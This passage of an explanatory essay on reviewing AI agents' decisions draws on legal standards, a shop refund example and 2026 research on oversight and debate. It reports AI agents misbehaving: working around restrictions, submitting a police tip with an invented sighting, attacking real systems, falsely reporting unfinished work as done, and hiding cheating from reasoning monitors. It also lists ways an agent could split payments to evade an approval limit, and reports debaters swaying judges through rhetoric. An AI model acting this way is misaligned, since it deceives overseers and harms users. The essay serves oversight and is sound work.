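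McMahon did not decide the arbitrary-and-capricious claim, so the ruling doesn't establish how that test applies to AI. But anyone applying it would find the facts troubling. Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting the country's diversity, and the reviewers treated that diversity as a reason to cancel. ChatGPT linked the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI because it celebrated "historic architecture and culture". It flagged discussions about Chinese American veterans but passed a programme for veterans in West Texas because it "focuses on veterans".

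A careful reader would have rejected some of these explanations. But McMahon found that the government couldn't identify any case in which the staff member disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and kept the grant. The agency's acting head, who didn't know that a chatbot had written the rationales, objected that some of them showed no connection to DEI, but the two staff members overruled the objection.

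*When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, by the law firm Sidley, calls the lack of any recorded disagreement a red flag. It is one, but frequent agreement isn't always a fault. The agency's heads had historically accepted its advisory council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. They had good reason to trust those recommendations, because expert panels and staff had already examined the proposals. Nobody had done comparable work before ChatGPT gave its answers.

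The government also argued that ChatGPT, not government staff, had made the classifications. McMahon rejected this because the staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. How the staff had worked came out only after a court order. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which explained how it had selected the grants, and later produced about 3,700 more. An overseer who wants to review decisions for reasonableness needs the prompt, the criteria and the evidence on file from the start.

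### Who is the "competent decision-maker"?

US law often judges conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, and Rane proposes this standard as a goal for AI. The reasonable person is not the average person, since an average driver may sometimes text at the wheel and a reasonable one doesn't. An agent that refuses claims without opening the photographs therefore acts unreasonably even if most of the shop's clerks do the same.

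The standard makes no allowance for low ability. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man ignored warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard, and it burned down his neighbour's property. He argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen the fire, but he lost. An overseer shouldn't excuse an agent's bad decision because the shop chose a cheap model.

The overseer also shouldn't judge with hindsight. When courts review police use of force, they consider how things looked to a reasonable officer at the scene. If the boot manufacturer discovers a bad batch of glue a month after the agent refused a refund, the refusal was wrong but may still have been reasonable. The shop should refund the customer, but it doesn't have to conclude that the agent reasoned badly or that the overseer should have caught the mistake.

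Rane argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number. Suppose two agents each get 8% of refunds wrong. One errs on claims that would divide experienced clerks, such as those for worn boots. The other mostly errs on claims no clerk would get wrong, such as one for a jacket that arrived with one sleeve. Reasonableness review would catch many of the second agent's errors but few of the first's. It therefore works best against strange mistakes, and the overseer will miss more of an agent's mistakes as they become more like human ones.

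Sometimes the shop may not want the agent to behave like a reasonable person. Rane notes that AI has succeeded at the board game Go and at predicting protein structures partly by finding solutions people wouldn't. An overseer who rejected every unfamiliar solution would lose much of the benefit. In such work it is better to test the result, if a test exists.

### Six questions for an overseer

The legal tests translate into questions that an overseer can ask about one decision.

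1. Did the agent use the current policy and get the checkable facts right?
2. Did it consider what the policy makes relevant, and leave out what the policy excludes?
3. Did it deal with the strongest evidence against its decision?
4. Do its reasons, if true, support the result?
5. Did it decide similar cases in the same way, or explain the difference?
6. Could a competent person have reached this result on this evidence?

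The overseer should answer the first question without deferring to the AI. On the other questions, a small flaw, such as a clumsy sentence about the colour of a jacket, is a reason to overturn the decision only if it could have changed the outcome.

The decision in this example passes. A customer wants a refund on a $220 waterproof jacket that leaks at the shoulders after ten months, and the agent refuses. It explains that the coating has worn thin only where rucksack straps rub, and that the customer carries a heavy pack most weekends. It acknowledges that the shop sells the jacket for hiking, but points out that the care label warns about straps and recommends a re-treatment that the customer never did. The agent refused two similar claims in the spring.

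The overseer would have paid, because they think a hiking jacket should survive a year of rucksacks. But the agent considered that argument and gave more weight to the label. A competent clerk could do the same, so the refusal stands. If the overseer feels strongly, they can ask the shop to change its policy on strap damage for everyone.

The next decision fails the check. A $60 head torch starts switching itself off after three months, and the customer sends a video of it failing with new batteries. The agent refuses the claim, saying that scratches on the casing show "ordinary wear", and doesn't mention the video. Scratches on the casing don't explain an electrical fault, and a week earlier the agent paid another customer for the same fault in the same model.

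The overseer has shown that this refusal lacks support, but not that the customer deserves the money, since the torch might have been in the sea. Courts often send unsupported decisions back to be reconsidered, but the outcome may be the same. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court set aside a financial regulator's order because its reasons were inadequate. The regulator reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

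An AI agent can go through that process in seconds. If the overseer only asks for a better explanation, the agent will probably give one for the same refusal. It is safer to have the agent examine the video in a new run, where it can't see the earlier answer. The overseer can also decide the claim themselves, which may be quicker for a $60 torch.

### Where the standard breaks down

**The range of reasonable answers is often vague.** Courts have resisted attempts to define such standards precisely. Rane describes a Nevada trial judge who told jurors that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because it considered reasonable doubt inherently qualitative.

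A shop can judge somewhat more precisely which decisions are reasonable by having several clerks independently decide the same claims, but a small panel may miss defensible answers. If one in five competent clerks would refuse a claim, there is about a 33% chance that a panel of five would include none of them. The range of defensible answers also varies from place to place. Rane gives the example of an AI that looks for poachers in African parks. It could mistake a farmer protecting livestock for a poacher because its developers in the United States never thought of the difference.

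When two readings of a rule are equally reasonable, upholding either may be the wrong response. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer and seller agreed on cotton to arrive by a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships had that name, and each party meant a different one. The court didn't enforce the contract. If a shop's policy keeps producing disputes like this, the shop should rewrite it.

**An AI can write a good explanation with little effort.** Caputo notes that a recent change to one number in a US air-quality standard took three years and came with a 200-page explanation. Such requirements are a burden, but a long and careful explanation from human officials at least suggests that someone did the work. An agent can write one for a decision it barely considered. The next section discusses the further problem of whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones.

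An overseer can partly guard against being swayed by good writing by looking at the evidence before the explanation and noting the two or three facts that matter most. They will then notice if the explanation leaves one out, however well written it is. The shop can also attach well-written explanations to seeded errors. If overseers approve more of these than of the same errors with plain explanations, they are responding to the writing.

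**Decisions that are each reasonable can form an unreasonable pattern.** If the shop's clerks were evenly split on whether to refuse each of 200 claims, they would refuse about 100. If the agent refuses 190, an overseer who reviews the refusals one at a time may properly uphold every one. But the agent has turned down about 90 more customers than the clerks would have, and at $140 a claim those customers have lost about $12,600.

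To catch this, someone has to review the overall pattern as a decision. They can ask whether the shop would adopt "refuse nearly all borderline claims" as a written policy. If it would, the agent is only being consistent. Otherwise, the shop should change the agent's instructions and reopen the affected claims, even though no single refusal was bad enough to overturn.

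## Checking whether a decision was made in bad faith

Suppose the refund agent refuses the claim for the peeling boots and reports that it examined all four photographs. According to the shop's log, it opened only two, neither of which shows the sole. A competent clerk might still have refused the claim, so the refusal could pass reasonableness review. But the overseer was relying on the agent's false report of which photographs it had examined.

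An overseer who checks for bad faith looks for signs of dishonesty and doesn't judge whether the decision was a good one. In a person, bad faith usually means a dishonest state of mind. The overseer doesn't have to settle whether an AI has a state of mind, because certain kinds of conduct leave traces that anyone can look for.

| Conduct | Example | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
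| False report | The agent reports examining photographs it never opened | The image viewer failed and returned a blank page |
| Concealment | It files a claim it refused as "withdrawn by customer" | A software fault attached the wrong label |
| Working around a restriction | It needs approval to pay more than $200, and pays a $380 claim in two halves | The customer made two separate claims |
| Serving a goal it was not given | It refuses more claims at the end of the month, which keeps the refund total down | Weaker claims arrive at the end of the month |

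Anthropic takes a similar approach in its research on agents that act against their users' instructions. Its examples include agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. Anthropic argues that developers can measure and guard against such failures once they have concrete cases.

If the overseer finds such conduct and no innocent explanation for it, they should stop deferring. They should decide the claim afresh, which may still mean refusing it, and look for the same conduct in the agent's other decisions.

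### Two legal models

The closest legal model is the business judgment rule, which protects company directors in the United States. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), Delaware's Supreme Court described it as a presumption that directors were informed, acted in good faith, and honestly believed they were serving the company. If they also had no personal stake in the decision, courts almost never overturn it.

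The rule can protect decisions that look plainly bad for business. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president refused to install floodlights. Every other major-league team played night games, and the Cubs were losing money. The president thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court let the decision stand because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

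Directors can lose this protection without lying to anyone. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chairman. The directors hadn't read the merger agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, although nobody had accused them of dishonesty. An agent that refuses a claim without opening the photographs is in a similar position, even if it never says it opened them.

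Some of the reasons for trusting directors don't apply to AI agents. Shareholders elect directors and can vote them out, and directors have reputations to lose. Courts also worry that directors who fear lawsuits will avoid worthwhile risks. But a reviewer with hindsight and less knowledge of the business may decide worse than the person under review, and that concern does apply to AI agents.

The second model is the law of *pretext*, a stated reason that hides the real one. A decision can pass reasonableness review and still be found pretextual. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US commerce secretary wanted the census to ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting-rights law. The record showed that he had wanted the question from the start, and that his staff had gone looking for another department to request it. The Supreme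 Court held that the evidence could reasonably support adding the question, but it called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back.

Employment cases offer a way to test for pretext. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a company refused to rehire a Black mechanic, citing his part in an illegal protest. The Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had rehired white workers who had done comparable things. But showing that an employer's stated reason is false doesn't establish why it made the decision. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Court held that a judge who disbelieves an employer's explanation may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

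### What agents have done recently

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier that year.

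According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

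An overseer should consider the submission and its content separately. The instructions didn't settle whether to submit a form, so submitting one was arguably a judgment call. But the tip contained an invented sighting, which was not a judgment call and fails the honesty test whatever the instructions allowed.

False reports to the agent's own user seem to be more common than such incidents. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes models that stopped early and presented the work as finished, played down problems, and cheated on very hard tasks without making this clear. They tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check. Greenblatt would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest", but he doubts that the models have coherent goals of their own or sabotage work intentionally.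 He suggests instead that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed.

Greenblatt's account is based mainly on personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced, and on unusually difficult tasks that ran for a long time unsupervised. Greenblatt expects these problems to be rarer in everyday programming, and saw about a 70% chance that they would shrink greatly within a year. But Greenblatt expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result.

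### Comparing the agent's report with the logs

The overseer should start with the logs, since a log that the agent can't edit is the most reliable evidence of what it did. For each action the agent reports, such as opening the photographs or searching for earlier claims, the overseer looks for a matching entry. Then they check the log for actions that the report leaves out and for anything the agent had no permission to do.

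A shop can automate much of this, but an AI doing the comparison needs the logs as well as the agent's report. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when they were looking for that exact type of cheating. Reviewers missed much more when not told what type to look for. "Check that every photograph the report mentions has an entry in the log" is therefore a better instruction than "check that the agent behaved well".

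### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. This reasoning may include a plan to get around a restriction or a consideration that the final explanation leaves out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect when another cheated on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

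But written reasoning can omit what drove the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so even a thorough explanation may not be candid.

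A model could use those hints without working anything out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When using a hint took several steps, models nearly always revealed in their reasoning that they had used it. The same may be true of refunds. A scheme to get around the $200 limit takes planning, so it would probably appear in the agent's reasoning. A slight lean towards refusing might never appear there, because it requires no planning.

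Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's disclosure that it exposed its models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot" during training. A shop that buys an agent should ask the developer whether the agent's reasoning was graded during training before relying on it.

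The clearest evidence from 2026 is a mistake that Anthropic made and corrected. In July it reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave them access. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they believed it. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

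Anthropic tested whether the models' stated beliefs affected their actions by restarting them from various points in the record and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software in a public repository, carried on much as before when the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its assumption about permission therefore seems to have affected what it did, whereas Mythos 5's talk of a simulation seems mostly not to have.

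Suppose a shop's AI agent refuses a refund for a leaking jacket, saying that rucksack straps have worn the coating. The shop can test this explanation by running the claim 20 times as it stands and 20 times with photographs that show no strap wear. If refusals fall from 19 to 3, the wear was driving the decision. If they fall only to 18, something else was probably enough to produce a refusal. That could be a second good reason, such as a missing receipt, so the overseer should look for one before concluding that the explanation was a pretext.

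Another reason to read the logs first is that the model's reasoning can mislead the reviewer. When Anthropic tested a new AI monitor on the records of these incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### Asking the agent

Asking the model is easy and sometimes works. Greenblatt found that a model which had presented unfinished work as complete would typically admit this immediately when asked whether it had followed the full instructions. Models were less forthcoming with AI reviewers, and often made excuses when one pointed out that something was missing.

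A model's answers can also depend on how the overseer asks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions about the incident, and was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. A denial is therefore weak evidence of good faith. An admission is more useful, but the overseer should confirm it in the logs, since a model may accept an accusation to please the accuser.

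Narrow questions, such as "Which photographs did you open?", are best because the overseer can check the answers against the log. If asked a broad question, such as "Did you treat this customer fairly?", the agent is likely to defend its decision again. The overseer should ask before revealing what the log contains.

### Looking for patterns across cases

Some bad conduct appears only occasionally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns security tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an overseer who checked five runs would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

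Other problems are invisible in any single case. Suppose the shop investigates 1,000 refund decisions and finds 80 wrong ones. In 60 of them the agent refused a customer who deserved the money, which favours the shop, and in 20 it paid a customer who didn't. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, the shop would expect 40 of each. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically strays by chance, is

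√(80 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.5

The excess of 20 is about 4.5 standard deviations, and chance would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 100,000 tries. The Supreme Court used the same calculation in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about who served on grand juries in a Texas county. The Court said that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

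The result depends heavily on what chance predicts. If 700 of the 1,000 customers deserved a refund, an agent that was equally likely to err on every claim would make about 56 of its 80 errors by refusing. The agent made 60, an excess of about one standard deviation, which is unremarkable. The shop should therefore compare error rates. The agent wrongly refused 60 of 700 deserving customers (8.6%) and wrongly paid 20 of 300 undeserving ones (6.7%). The shop also needs a large enough sample of errors. If it had found only 8 errors, 6 of them in its favour, chance alone would produce at least that many in its favour about 14% of the time, even if errors were equally likely to go either way.

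Even a gap of 4.5 standard deviations shows only that the agent's decisions are biased, not why. The agent might be trying to save the shop money, or the policy might describe ordinary wear in detail and barely mention faults, or wear might be easier to see in photographs. An honest clerk with the same policy and photographs could produce the same imbalance. US constitutional law also distinguishes bias from motive. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to a police force failed a written test far more often than white applicants, and the Supreme Court held that this alone didn't prove intent to discriminate.

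To narrow down the cause, the shop can run 200 past claims through the agent twice, once with the month's refund total in its instructions and once without. If the agent refuses noticeably more claims when it can see the total, the total is influencing its decisions even though nobody told it to save money. If the refusal rate stays the same, the shop should look at the policy's wording next. Customers lose the same money either way, so the shop should correct the bias without waiting to find the cause.

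### Can a developer rule bad faith out in advance?

A shop would need fewer of these checks if it knew that its agent's underlying model didn't behave this way. Developers try to provide that assurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment (a tendency to act against what the developer intends) that affects their behaviour widely and that nobody has noticed. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. It lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

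In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

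The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why such assurance is hard to give. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. And when a model does well on a developer's alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught it to pass them.

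If the risk is low mainly because models can't do much damage, the assurance weakens with each more capable model. It also provides little assurance about lesser misconduct, such as false reports about photographs. A shop should therefore repeat its own checks whenever it changes the model, and it can limit the possible damage by restricting the agent's permissions.

### What the check misses

**A bad-faith check does not catch honest incompetence.** Suppose the agent opens every photograph, reports accurately what it did and stays within its limits, but always mistakes failed glue for ordinary wear. If all 80 of its errors per 1,000 claims are of this kind, the check catches none of them. The check is therefore enough on its own only for decisions where the shop has already measured the agent's accuracy and is content with it. For other decisions, the overseer also needs to ask the questions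 from reasonableness review.

**A capable agent acting in bad faith can make every decision look reasonable.** On many claims, both answers are defensible, so an agent could consistently choose the one that served some other goal, give sound reasons each time and leave an accurate log. In the farming experiment described earlier, agents with hidden instructions swayed most of the specialists while arguing honestly for defensible options.

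There is little sign that current models act in bad faith on their own initiative. In its security incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence, and the behaviour that Greenblatt describes is often clumsy enough to be exposed by a direct question. But a more capable agent might act in bad faith and still pass the kinds of checks that produced these findings.

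Comparing many decisions offers some protection, but only if the overseer guesses which goal to test for. Suppose clerks would refuse half of all borderline claims and the agent refuses 55%. In a month with 300 such claims, the agent refuses about 15 more than the clerks would, or 1.7 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Over a year the excess grows to 180, or 6 standard deviations. However, the shop has to estimate the clerks' rate from a sample. If the clerks independently decided 300 claims, the estimate could be off by nearly 6 percentage points, which is more than the 5-point difference between the agent and the clerks. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 2,400 claims.

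## Judging with the help of debate and critique

A capable agent can make many wrong decisions look reasonable, and an overseer working alone may not find the weak point in its argument. A second AI can help look for it. In critique, an AI examines an answer and reports any flaws it finds. In debate, the overseer judges between two opposing AIs. Either way, the overseer can concentrate on a few disputed points instead of deciding the whole matter again.

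### A short refund debate

A customer wants a refund on a $260 tent because a pole snapped on its second trip. The shop gives refunds for faults but not for damage from winds above 40 mph. The file contains 43 messages, 12 photographs and a weather report, and the agent has refused the claim. The shop has one AI defend the refusal and another argue for payment.

1. The AI defending the refusal cites a weather station that recorded gusts of 52 mph that night.
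2. The AI arguing for payment replies that the station is on a ridge nine miles away, while the campsite was in a sheltered valley.
3. The first AI accepts this, but quotes message 31, in which the customer wrote that "it was blowing a gale".
4. The second AI replies that the customer was describing the drive home the next day.

The judge reads message 31 and the messages just before and after it, and confirms that the customer was describing the drive. The AI defending the refusal has offered no other evidence of strong wind at the campsite, so the judge overturns the refusal after reading three messages instead of the whole file.

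This shortcut works only if each AI finds the evidence that helps its side. Suppose message 12 mentions that a friend tripped over the tent. Citing this would help the AI defending the refusal, but if that AI overlooks the message, the judge will probably never learn about the fall.

Some disputes also aren't about facts. The AIs might agree that the wind was about 35 mph and still disagree about whether a pole that breaks on its second trip is faulty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people break up a hard question, experts may still disagree about some of the parts. Breaking it up helps only if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole.

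### How few judgments might be enough

In theory, a judge may need to look at very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits (single yes-or-no values) a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They use cross-examination, in which one debater writes out the result of every step in a long calculation. The other debater either accepts the calculation or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has *s* simple steps, the judge reads at most

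log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. For about a million steps, that makes 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed step, two for its inputs and one for its result. For a billion steps, it makes 33.

But most decisions aren't pure calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends the idea to reasoning that depends on human judgment. Its example is an AI that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. People would check only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

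"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater need only limited effort. In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computation to win. Under the newer protocol, it needs little more than it would take to solve the problem correctly, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that careful people could check, given enough time, and to predict how people would judge each step. The theory also defines a right answer by human judgment. It allows for some random variation in what people say, but if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, debate will reproduce their mistake.

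An honest debater must also be able to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so exactly one of the million claims is false. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but both debaters may be unable to find its factors. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can't say where. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

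The same three researchers propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still breaks the problem into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then dispute one of these estimates, and it has no reliable way to win if it can't tell the false part from the true ones either. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent. This guarantee requires a form of stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates must not change the final answer.

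These results show that honest debaters can win if judges settle the disputed steps correctly. Whether real judges do so has to be tested by experiment.

### Why hidden evidence flattered debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later supported the idea with experiments. In both, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer.

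This arrangement favoured debate in two ways. A debater could help the judge just by quoting the right passage, so part of debate's benefit came from supplying missing evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. The consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and the judge had nobody else to consult.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested maths, programming and logic problems in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

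An overseer with the whole refund file open is in the same position as those later judges. But no overseer has time to read 43 messages for every tent refund. Evidence they don't have time to find is almost the same as evidence hidden from them, so debate may help a busy overseer more than the later results suggest.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific pair of statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

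| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a confidence-weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, so the improvement amounts to about 15 more correct answers. That group also started out less accurate than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. The lack of any gain from consultancy is less surprising given that the AI had to argue for the false statement half the time. An AI that chooses which answer to defend would probably be a better adviser.

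The 65.3% comes from a reanalysis of the debate data that gave more weight to the votes of more confident people. Individuals in those data were right 61.3% of the time, so weighted voting added about four points. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. People were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

A longer exchange seems to help. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues described earlier, people who saw a single round of opposing arguments did no better than the AI alone or than unaided people.

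### Judges can fall for rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win by manipulating the judge. In the study, 369 people read debates about detective stories without having read the stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four techniques: returning to a point planted early, making logical errors that sound convincing, using needless jargon, or padding its case.

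These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show which techniques worked. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. However, the debaters were only following instructions, and an AI trained to win might find more effective techniques.

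Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that suspect spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the particular suspects may explain part of the gap. A shop can randomize which side goes first so that the order doesn't consistently favor payment or refusal.

Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a manipulative technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive, were right 46% of the time. More careful readers may have been more likely to mention physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to look for it would help. Still, it takes little effort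 to ask a refund judge which photograph or message supports the verdict.

### When an AI judge gains from a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simpler setup that would be easy to copy. A strong AI solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy of the same AI acted as critic, saying whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also heard from the first AI alone, a setup called open consultancy.

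The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Strong AI and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
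|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

(The last column covers verdicts that turned out to be right. The last two changes in score could be chance.)

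With simpler instructions to the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable. Using that figure, the gains on three of the five pairs ranged from about 7 to 16 points.

Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It had rejected too many correct solutions, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it approved more of them.

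Two conditions separated the pairs that gained from the pairs that didn't. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the strong AI was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough. Second, the judge had to test what the critic said, for example by tracing the program on the input that the critic claimed would make it fail. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. This explanation is promising, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

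Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the extra computing power doesn't explain the benefit.

In the successful pairs, judges scored within 3 points of their critics but also inherited many of the critics' mistakes. Most of these mistakes were failures to object to a wrong solution, so a critic's lack of objection is weaker evidence that a solution is correct than it may seem.

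Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results when AIs judged the debates about science and technology. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. An arrangement that helps human overseers may not help an AI in the same role.

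### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that if a debater can learn a judge's weaknesses, adding judges with different weaknesses should make it harder for the debater to win. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and suggests diverse juries as a defence.

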